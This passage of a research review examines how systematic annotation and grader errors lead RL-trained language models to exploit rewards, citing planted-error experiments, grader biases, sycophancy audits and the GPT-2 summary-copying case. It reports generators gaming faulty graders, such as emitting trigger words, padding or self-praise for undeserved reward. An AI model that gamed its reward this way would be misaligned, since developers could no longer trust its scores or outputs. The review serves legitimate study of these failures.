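Pang and colleagues ran two more Sudoku experiments in which every label was correct. One tested an accidental correlation in a dataset of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. Of the invalid grids, 99.9% happened to repeat a digit among the last nine. The reward model learned to check for this repetition and largely ignored the other rules of Sudoku. In the first 1,500 steps of training, outputs without such a repetition earned an average reward of at least 0.98, although 92.8% of them were invalid.

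The other experiment tested a coverage gap in which every labelled grid ended in 1. The reward model accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit.

| Planted fault | Wrong labels | Held-out accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled grids ending in 7 | 500 of 1,000,000 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
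| Accidental link with non-repetition | none | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Endings absent from the data | none | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The reward and validity figures in the middle row cover the first 1,500 steps. Someone who saw only the rewards and the outputs could not tell which of the three generators had learned from wrong labels.

### What the Sudoku design leaves open

The mislabelled grids were also the only grids ending in 7, so the experiment combines a systematic annotation error with a coverage gap. In an ordinary collection, about one in nine valid grids ends in 7. If the same were true of the 500,000 invalid grids, about 55,000 correctly labelled grids would end in 7, compared with 500 mislabelled ones. A reward model could then hardly treat a final 7 as a sign of validity. The result therefore applies to markers that appear only in mislabelled examples. Length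 is different because annotators see many long texts and judge some of them correctly.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the 500 grids are missing rather than mislabelled. A reward model trained that way would have no information about grids ending in 7. In the coverage-gap experiment, missing data alone led the reward model to accept two-thirds of invalid grids, and the generator failed just as badly. The wrong labels may have made acceptance certain and determined which digit the generator chose, but how much of the failure they caused is unknown. Pang and colleagues told their conference audience that 0.05% of annotation errors "can lead to total generation failure", but the design cannot separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of lacking correct ones.

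The models were tiny; the generator had 43,000 parameters, whereas even small chatbots have around a billion. A larger generator might complete the grids properly and have less to gain from the shortcut. But Pang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with traffic control and other simulated tasks, in which more capable agents were better at exploiting a flawed reward and ended with less true reward. It is unclear from the Sudoku result alone which effect would be stronger at a larger scale.

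Pang and colleagues also chose the KL coefficient β, from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, that gave the highest learned reward, in order to make exploitation visible. They note that a larger β may lower the learned reward while raising true quality, so the 85% is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. However, a developer who can see only the learned reward might well make the same choice.

Finally, the share of wrong labels stayed at 0.05% throughout, so the experiment gives no threshold for exploitation. It also has no arm with 500 randomly placed errors. Pang and colleagues leave the relation between a marker's frequency and the severity of exploitation to future work. They claim only to have shown that the failure can happen, and one badly arranged data set is enough to show that.

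### How much random error training tolerates

Later experiments vary the share of errors, but most place the errors at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), a typical example for preference labels, swapped 20, 30 or 40% of the labels in two collections of comparisons. It then trained generators by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the generator to the comparisons without a separate reward model. On the HH-RLHF comparisons, the share of outputs that beat a reference fell from 84.5% with clean labels to 81.8% at 20% swaps and 79.6% at 40%. On the other collection it fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. A loss of about five points is small given that swapping 40% of labels moves every preference four-fifths of the way to an even split.

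Training can tolerate some swapped labels, but not once they outnumber the correct ones. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes training a model of about 3 billion parameters with 30% and 60% of labels swapped. Every method performed worse as the share of swapped labels rose. At 60%, most labels favour the worse output, so even random errors consistently push training towards it.

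Neither experiment tied the errors to a marker. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) came closer in an experiment on comparisons, mentioned in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies. They made the errors depend on features of the options, and in some settings this significantly degraded a method built to withstand noise.

Most of the 58 studies concern automatic graders. In tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code, or with a language model that judges the output. A grader makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Planting an error in a grader involves no annotators and no reward model training, so these experiments test only how a generator responds to a faulty reward. However, the experimenter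 knows exactly which outputs are wrongly rewarded.

For random errors, theory reduces the two rates to one number,

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

which is the factor by which errors shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong outputs. If both rates equal ε, J is the 1 − 2ε that appeared in the model of randomly flipped comparisons. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training slows when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, experiments on writing code agreed. They also showed that J is not quite sufficient. At J = 0.3, the generator scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

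The amount of random error a generator can tolerate depends on the model and training setup. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A different 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another study in the review, by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

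Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the structure of random errors as well as their rate. They trained models to write short Python programs, with three unit tests for each problem, and reversed test results. For their main experiment they either reversed all the results for every attempt at a problem or left them all alone. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average performance stayed within one point of the clean baseline for rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then fell substantially from 40%. (At 20%, the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly three points.)

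Plesner and colleagues then compared four error structures at the same rate of 10%. The 8-billion-parameter model finished at 0.883 when whole groups of attempts flipped together, about the same as the 0.884 it reached without planted errors, but at 0.852 when each test result flipped independently. The training method compares attempts at the same problem, so flipping whole groups reverses the comparisons in one group in ten and leaves the rest intact, whereas independent flips distort comparisons within nearly every group. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the ranking is tentative. Still, errors that occurred together did no more harm than isolated ones, which fits the earlier distinction between correlated and systematic errors. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they point out that this does not model a grader with persistent blind spots.

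### Random and systematic errors in the same grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of error into the same grader. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. In some runs the grader accepted a random share of wrong answers, and in others it accepted every output that contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly at the first attempt.

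| Planted error | 1.7 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

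Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly at the sampling setting used in training, so training with the "python" grader made them far worse. The error rates are not strictly equal, because the word-based rules make more mistakes as the generator uses the word more often. This puts the systematic errors at a disadvantage only once training is under way. At the start, the grader that caused the collapse accepted very few wrong answers, while the random grader accepted up to half of them throughout training.

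Egashira and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether the error rate matters, using a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. They removed one side of the accepted range. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of outputs, yet training with it gave worse results, especially for the larger model. The generator presumably learns to aim too high or too low when the errors are all on one side.

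Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When a grader rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models still scored 85.2% and 93.0%, because they could learn another format. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one added repetitive English words that got its answers past the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later. This supports He's argument that overrating bad outputs is the more dangerous error.

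The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the task is narrow, and the experimenters wrote the errors by hand.

### Which markers a generator finds

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what else the generator does when it writes each word. Outputs that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly. Training stalled because nearly every output already earned full reward, so getting the sum right earned nothing more. With "python", the models began to write code that they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

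To see whether this holds more generally, Egashira and colleagues planted about 60 three-word phrases, one per training run, and the grader gave full reward to every output containing that run's phrase. They chose phrases that the 7-billion-parameter model already used in 5 to 15% of its outputs, and measured whether outputs with each phrase were better or worse than average. Rewarding "to the result", a common phrase associated with good answers, led to an accuracy of 0.68. Rewarding "reason step by", which was about as common but associated with bad answers, led to 0.02, as the generator repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with bad answers but was only half as common, and training reached 0.89, as if the grader had no fault. The reward rule was the same for all three phrases, so it cannot explain the last result on its own. They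 suggest that a rare phrase linked to failure disappears as the generator learns to answer correctly.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model never wrote the word and training proceeded normally, as the covariance theorem predicts.

Generators exploited grading errors tied to answer length less readily than errors tied to a single word. In the length runs, the grader accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain interval. In most runs, it accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout, and the only effect was slower training. Generators exploited the error more when the interval was wider or lay around 300 tokens, where correct answers tended to fall anyway. An interval is hard to hit because the generator has to stop at the right moment. A rule that favours longer answers may well be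 easier to learn, since it rewards every increase in length, but this experiment did not include one.

Egashira and colleagues also varied how reliably the grader made its mistake. When the "python" rule applied to 80% of outputs with the word, it no longer caused a full collapse, although learning was much slower. At 50%, the models did not learn to exploit the rule, and training was close to normal. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a dose-response curve for systematic error. The curve is much steeper than the theory of comparisons suggests, where a rule that decides 40% of choices already shifts the generator. This is probably because a correct answer was always rewarded and these models could learn to give one. Where real quality is harder to achieve or recognise, exploiting a rule that works half the time could still be the best option.

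### A biased judge of open-ended text

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in the scores a language model gave to open-ended answers. Unlike arithmetic problems, these have no single right answer, so the model graded them against written criteria. One copy of the model gave an ordinary score. Another checked for a marker, and the experimenters added 0.5 to the score whenever it found one. The four markers were certain words, phrases of blessing, a rigid format and praise for the answer itself. The experimenters trained a generator with 4 billion parameters on either medical questions or instructions with detailed requirements, which made eight combinations of marker and training data.

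In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began after 68 to 478 steps. In most of these six runs, use of the marker then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The other two runs, with blessings in the instruction task and the rigid format in the medical task, showed no exploitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that these markers were too rare for the generator to discover in the time available.

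Separate tests confirmed that quality suffered. On a medical benchmark, the generator scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, but 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise. It scored 44.4 when the judge rewarded certain words and 43.2 when the judge rewarded blessings, so it lost most of the gain from training but still did slightly better than before. On the instruction benchmark, the generator did worse than before training with each of the three exploited biases.

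The timing of exploitation agrees with the arithmetic experiments. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each marker was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. In each task, the more a marker accompanied good answers, the sooner the generator exploited it. Self-praise in the instruction task, which mostly accompanied poor answers, took the longest. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule. But annotators are probably most likely to overrate features that often accompany quality, such as detail or confidence, and if the pattern holds, a generator would exploit those first.

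### Persistent errors in real graders

Planted errors matter partly because real graders also make systematic mistakes, whose direction depends on the type of grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes fixed rules as prone to rejecting correct answers and language-model judges as prone to accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the dangerous error when the generator can learn what triggers it. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues (2026), using a judge that over-rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, ended up with a generator that produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained against a yes-or-no judge with ten random seeds, and five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

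Yet a grader can make the same mistakes every time without any such collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 tasks from a public collection, with an average of three tests per task. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time the model writes them. In a second set of runs, Zhang instead based the reward on about a hundred additional tests per task. Zhang preregistered the plan and success criteria and ran each version with five random seeds.

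The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, below the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set. The share of wrongly rewarded programs also did not grow during training. An audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the programs that earned an undeserved reward.

The probable explanation is that these programs had no feature in common. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of mistake. A faulty program that passes the tests for one task earns nothing on the next, so the generator has no general habit to learn. The word "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every question. Persistent errors therefore lead to exploitation only if the mislabelled outputs share a feature that the generator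 can reproduce across many inputs. Zhang found the same pattern in short training runs of two other models, with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, but does not extend the conclusion to larger models or longer training.

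## Audits of what annotators reward by mistake

Ordinary preference data, unlike data with planted errors, does not record which labels are wrong. An auditor can count how often annotators chose the longer or more flattering reply, but needs other evidence that those choices were mistakes. The audits in this section examine real labels or collect new ones from people, without training a generator.

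### Rewriting replies to isolate a feature

Long replies usually contain more information, and competent answers to technical questions often use jargon. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness from what normally accompanies them. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen only that feature, for instance by making it longer, and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer because rewriting can cause unintended changes in style.

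Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%, so the reward models did not favour jargon overall but penalised it much less than people did. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. They chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much. Because people shared this strongest preference of the five, an audit that looked only for strong preferences in reward models would have singled out the wrong feature.

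On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this is noise, because people often disagreed with each other. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement, but they count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so only about one majority in six was unanimous. The gap between people and models on length is harder to dismiss as noise. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models in 60.1%, and careless voting would have pulled the human figure towards 50%. The rewriting was also imperfect, since the paper's sample of a lengthened answer includes new facts, such as a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. However, new facts should have made the longer versions more attractive, and people still tended to reject them.

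### What the training labels contained

All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, a public collection that pools several sets of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. Annotators had chosen the reply formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other reply was not, and the reply containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. They conclude that reward models magnify such imbalances. The correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices averaged 0.36 on the rewritten pairs, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

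An imbalance in the labels does not show that the annotators were wrong. Answers with more jargon won slightly more than half of the ordinary comparisons but lost 79% of those in which the rest of the answer stayed much the same. The simplest explanation is that jargon tends to accompany better answers, in which case the training labels could be correct and the fault would be an accidental correlation. But jargon may also have impressed the original annotators and not the later judges, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, an isolated feature is easier to notice. Relabelling the Skywork comparisons could help decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

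The reward models' preference for length is more puzzling. Length correlated with people's choices about equally in the training labels and in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version, so the models probably did not simply copy this preference from the labels. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which the correlation between reward and length grew as the labels became more random.

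To reduce the reward models' reliance on these features, Bharadwaj and colleagues added between 500 and 1,000 artificial comparisons for each feature. They started with comparisons in which neither reply had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen reply to this new version. The average difference between how often people and reward models chose the reply with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

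Disagreement fell clearly only for vagueness, by 22.7 points, and jargon, by 17.0 points. For length, it fell by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose slightly for lists and agreeing with the user. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, and the new comparisons made the models favour them too little.

This treatment made each feature appear more often in the rejected responses without correcting any labels. This would counteract an accidental correlation as well as an annotation error, so the treatment's success does not show which was present.

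Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* by using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a text as a few features people can recognise. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the method to six preference datasets and found that five to ten concepts, including replies of several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal. If so few concepts matter, auditors could examine each by hand, though they would still have to decide whether annotators were right to reward it.

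### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers look for ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

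Some pairs included a reply to a different request as a check on attention. The crowdworkers correctly marked these replies as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators' general impression of a reply influences how they judge its details.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously. They then labelled 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Compared with these labels, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in confident text and fewer in cautious text. They even judged cautious outputs less accurate than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found them more accurate. (Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

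This is good evidence of a systematic annotation error. The crowdworkers were judging whether a text was factually wrong, which should not depend on taste, and their mistakes favoured an identifiable group of outputs. Their agreement with each other on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hosking and colleagues describe this as good, but it did not reveal the problem.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers who supplied the reference labels had also proposed the hypothesis, and concede their labels are not strictly unbiased. The experiment also measured errors in finding faults, whereas reward models usually learn from overall preferences. Confidence did correlate strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68), but the researchers could not tell whether confident wording raised the ratings or better answers seemed more confident.

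### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether annotators reward chatbots for agreeing with people. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted annotators' choices from these features. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that annotators would prefer a reply, though not always the best. Being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

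No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. That gap is small, but at a KL coefficient of 0.1 it would multiply the odds of the feature by about 11.

Annotators who prefer agreement may be judging correctly, since users are often right. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a reply that endorsed the false belief and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and each endorsement was the draft that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. The experiment shows that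 non-experts can be persuaded to make this error, but it does not measure how often they make it in ordinary annotation.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote on replies from competing chatbots, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on two sets of examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

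| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These results support the original finding but make it look less like an annotation error. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger where the user was right about a fact than where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It also shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points as the stakes of the claim rose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many valid claims, annotators can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a reward model can still learn from this accidental correlation to reward agreement in general.

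Chatbot Arena looks more like a case of error. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and the preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than outsiders do. But the collections also differ in their prompts and chatbots, so comparing them is not a proper test of the conjecture. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that preferred replies in four data sets were more sycophantic than rejected ones, again by small margins.

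### Machine annotators

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. The annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and explained their choices in writing.

The models chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. When judging overall quality, models and people chose the longer reply at almost the same rate if the replies differed in length by less than a quarter. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Many models also favoured replies from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a machine annotator with a related generator, and nine showed an excess preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that judge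 images as well as text, also found a bias towards long replies and the models' own outputs. The gap between models and people can be much larger for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The order of the replies also affects which one the models choose. When Mikhailov and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, the models chose whichever reply came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The rate for the first position ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5 to 45.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. This bias is consistent, but a generator can do little to exploit it. If developers shuffle the order, the errors fall on good and bad replies alike, as random errors would, and a generator cannot learn to write replies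 that come first. It can, however, learn to write longer replies or use a familiar style if annotators favour those.

Machine annotators also share many of their mistakes. The five best models in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other (κ = 0.46) more than with people (κ = 0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same answer and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote among the five was slightly less accurate than the best single model. Models from the same family agreed with each other barely more than unrelated ones did, so using models from several companies would probably not remove these errors.

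The claim that machine errors are more uniform than human ones is less certain. Only one person labelled each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so the data do not show how often two people make the same mistake. If that person mislabelled a pair, every model that answered correctly would count as wrong, which exaggerates the overlap between the models' errors. It is safer to assume uniform errors when a single model labels the whole data set.

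The models' explanations are not a reliable check on their choices. When a model chose wrongly, its explanation was coherent but defended the wrong answer. Human readers who saw only the explanation could identify the model's choice 87% of the time and the correct one only 2% of the time.

### Annotators under strain

Annotators' preferences might also depend on their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained strain begin to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, affirm feelings unconditionally and postpone practical advice. Annotators who share an employer, quotas and disturbing material could all shift in this direction. The strain might carry over from content moderation work or come from conversations about abuse or suicide that they have to rate.

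Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a proposal with an audit plan, not a finding. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They do not claim direct evidence that people who compare chatbot replies were affected in this way, or that strain changed their labels.

The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for unconditional comfort grows as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of what each annotator saw and chose could test this. Outsiders can test the hypothesis indirectly by checking whether finished models give extra comfort in replies about grief, abuse or loneliness but not in replies to neutral questions, as they should if it is correct. A general effort to make a chatbot warmer should affect both kinds of reply.

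The plan calls for 200 prompts and at least five replies to each. A pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this pilot only as a test of their measurements, and it could not show that strain caused any difference it found. Companies may deliberately train chatbots to comfort distressed users, and a pattern in Tulu 3 could come from a machine annotator, since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for it. An experiment in which people rated replies under neutral and stressful conditions would be more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest one, but note that it would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

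### Error, taste or fair guess

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time. They may be careless, or they may like longer replies, in which case their labels are right as long as the designers want to please readers. They may also lack the time to check the content and guess that the longer reply contains more. This guess may usually be correct, but whenever it is wrong, the annotator rewards a long reply with little in it. These errors are systematic even if guessing this way is sensible, and a generator can easily produce the kind of text they reward.

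When pairs are rewritten to keep the content the same, annotators have no reason to guess, so any preference that persists is probably a taste or an error. Expert relabelling can show whether annotators got facts wrong, but it reveals little about taste. Giving annotators more time for each item should reduce errors caused by haste without removing real tastes. The table shows which of these kinds of evidence each study has.

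| Study | Content held fixed? | Check on the correct label | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Approximately, by rewriting | Researchers' own votes, for vagueness only | 3–4 minutes for crowdworkers |
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Researchers' own labels on 300 outputs per error type | Not varied |
| Sharma and colleagues, existing labels | Only by statistical adjustment | None | Not varied |
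| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | No | User's belief chosen to be false | Not varied; no fact-checking allowed |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No | A language model's verdict on the user's claim | Not varied |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | No | Review of each annotator's work | 12 minutes on average |

None of these studies gave the same comparisons to hurried and unhurried annotators, so the evidence about haste is indirect. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* had plenty of time and still chose the longer reply in 60.2% of comparisons. The crowdworkers in the rewriting experiment had less time, yet mostly rejected the longer version when the extra text was largely padding. The tasks and annotators differed, but the results suggest that people prefer longer replies mainly for their content. If so, much of the link between length and high ratings in ordinary data comes from correct labels,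 unlike in the negotiation example.

Researchers often use human readers as the standard for machine annotators. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. It compared five models with two people on 30 pairs in which one side used markdown formatting. The people chose the formatted side 57% of the time. Four of the models chose it much more often, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. With so few judgments, the human figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

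The definition of bias in *Judging the Judges* works for matters of taste but fails when people and models make the same mistake. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references sway both human judges and language models. Under this definition, a model that favours fake references as much as people do is unbiased, even though it rewards an obvious fault. To expose such an error, auditors need to check the facts independently of both human and model judgments.

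## Generators trained on real human ratings

The audits found labels that are probably wrong, and the experiments with planted errors showed what generators can do with wrong labels. A training run on real ratings could link these findings by showing that annotators overrated a recognisable kind of text and that the generator then wrote more of it. Counting that kind of text in the generator's outputs shows whether it became more common, but separate evidence is needed to show that annotators overrated it.

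### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI saw four summaries of the same text and chose the best. Their instructions were to look for a useful, accurate summary that made sense on its own, and to treat any information not in the source as a fault. The instructions did not mention copying. The main generators learned from 60,000 such choices. The researchers collected labels throughout training and regularly refitted the reward model, so annotators kept judging recent outputs.

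The generators learned to copy whole sentences. The table shows the share of summary sentences that also appear in the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate. The figures come from OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

| Summariser | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
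| Starting model | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on annotators' choices | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate reference summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then annotators' choices | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries written by people | 1.1% | 3.3% | not checked | not checked |

A small reward for copying could have caused a change of this size. The researchers scaled the reward so that the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, and they used a KL coefficient of 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. If we treat the shares of copied sentences as shares of copied summaries, then by the formula for the optimum, copying would have needed to earn only about 0.12 more reward on Reddit and 0.6 more on news. The real differences in reward may have been larger, since training probably stopped short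 of the optimum.

The generator copied selectively. On news, it opened with the first three words of the article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article began with a label such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "so". The starting model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have contributed only a preference for copying, not the selectivity.

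In new comparisons, each decided by a majority vote of three annotators, people preferred the copying generator's summaries to the human reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. An even cruder program that took only the first three sentences beat the generator in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons. The generator scored lower on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with the reference summaries, than the model trained only to imitate those summaries.

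### Were the annotators wrong?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model usually got its facts wrong, but a sentence copied from the source was usually true, so annotators who followed their instructions would have rewarded it. The accuracy checks fit this explanation, since only the generators that copied heavily were accurate on most Reddit posts. If this explanation is complete, the labels were correct and the fault was in the instructions, which left out something the designers wanted. The negotiating agents of 2017 had a similar problem, because their reward gave no credit for intelligible English.

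The other explanation is that annotators took a shortcut. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better than the copied text, so they did not understand why annotators rejected them. Checking a summary against an article takes time, but copied sentences are easy to spot. OpenAI suspected that annotators worked quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". That would be a systematic annotation error with copying as its marker. But the researchers inferred the rule from the annotators' choices and incentive to work fast, without observing anyone use it.

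Ziegler and colleagues compared the annotators' choices with those of two researchers on 100 questions from each of two tasks. Guessing among the four options would give 25% agreement.

| Agreement on the best of four | Positive story endings | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 38% | 46% |
| Between a researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Between researchers | 62% | 61% |

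If annotators shared the researchers' standard and merely slipped more often, a researcher and an annotator should agree more often than two annotators do. That was the case when people chose the most positive continuation of a story. On summaries, annotators agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a different standard. The evidence is weak, though. The researcher–annotator figure has a margin of 5 points either way, and all the summaries came from the starting model, which rarely copied, so the different standard may have concerned something else. (The paper's main text also gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, whereas its detailed table assigns these figures to pairs of annotators. If the main text is right, the clue disappears.)

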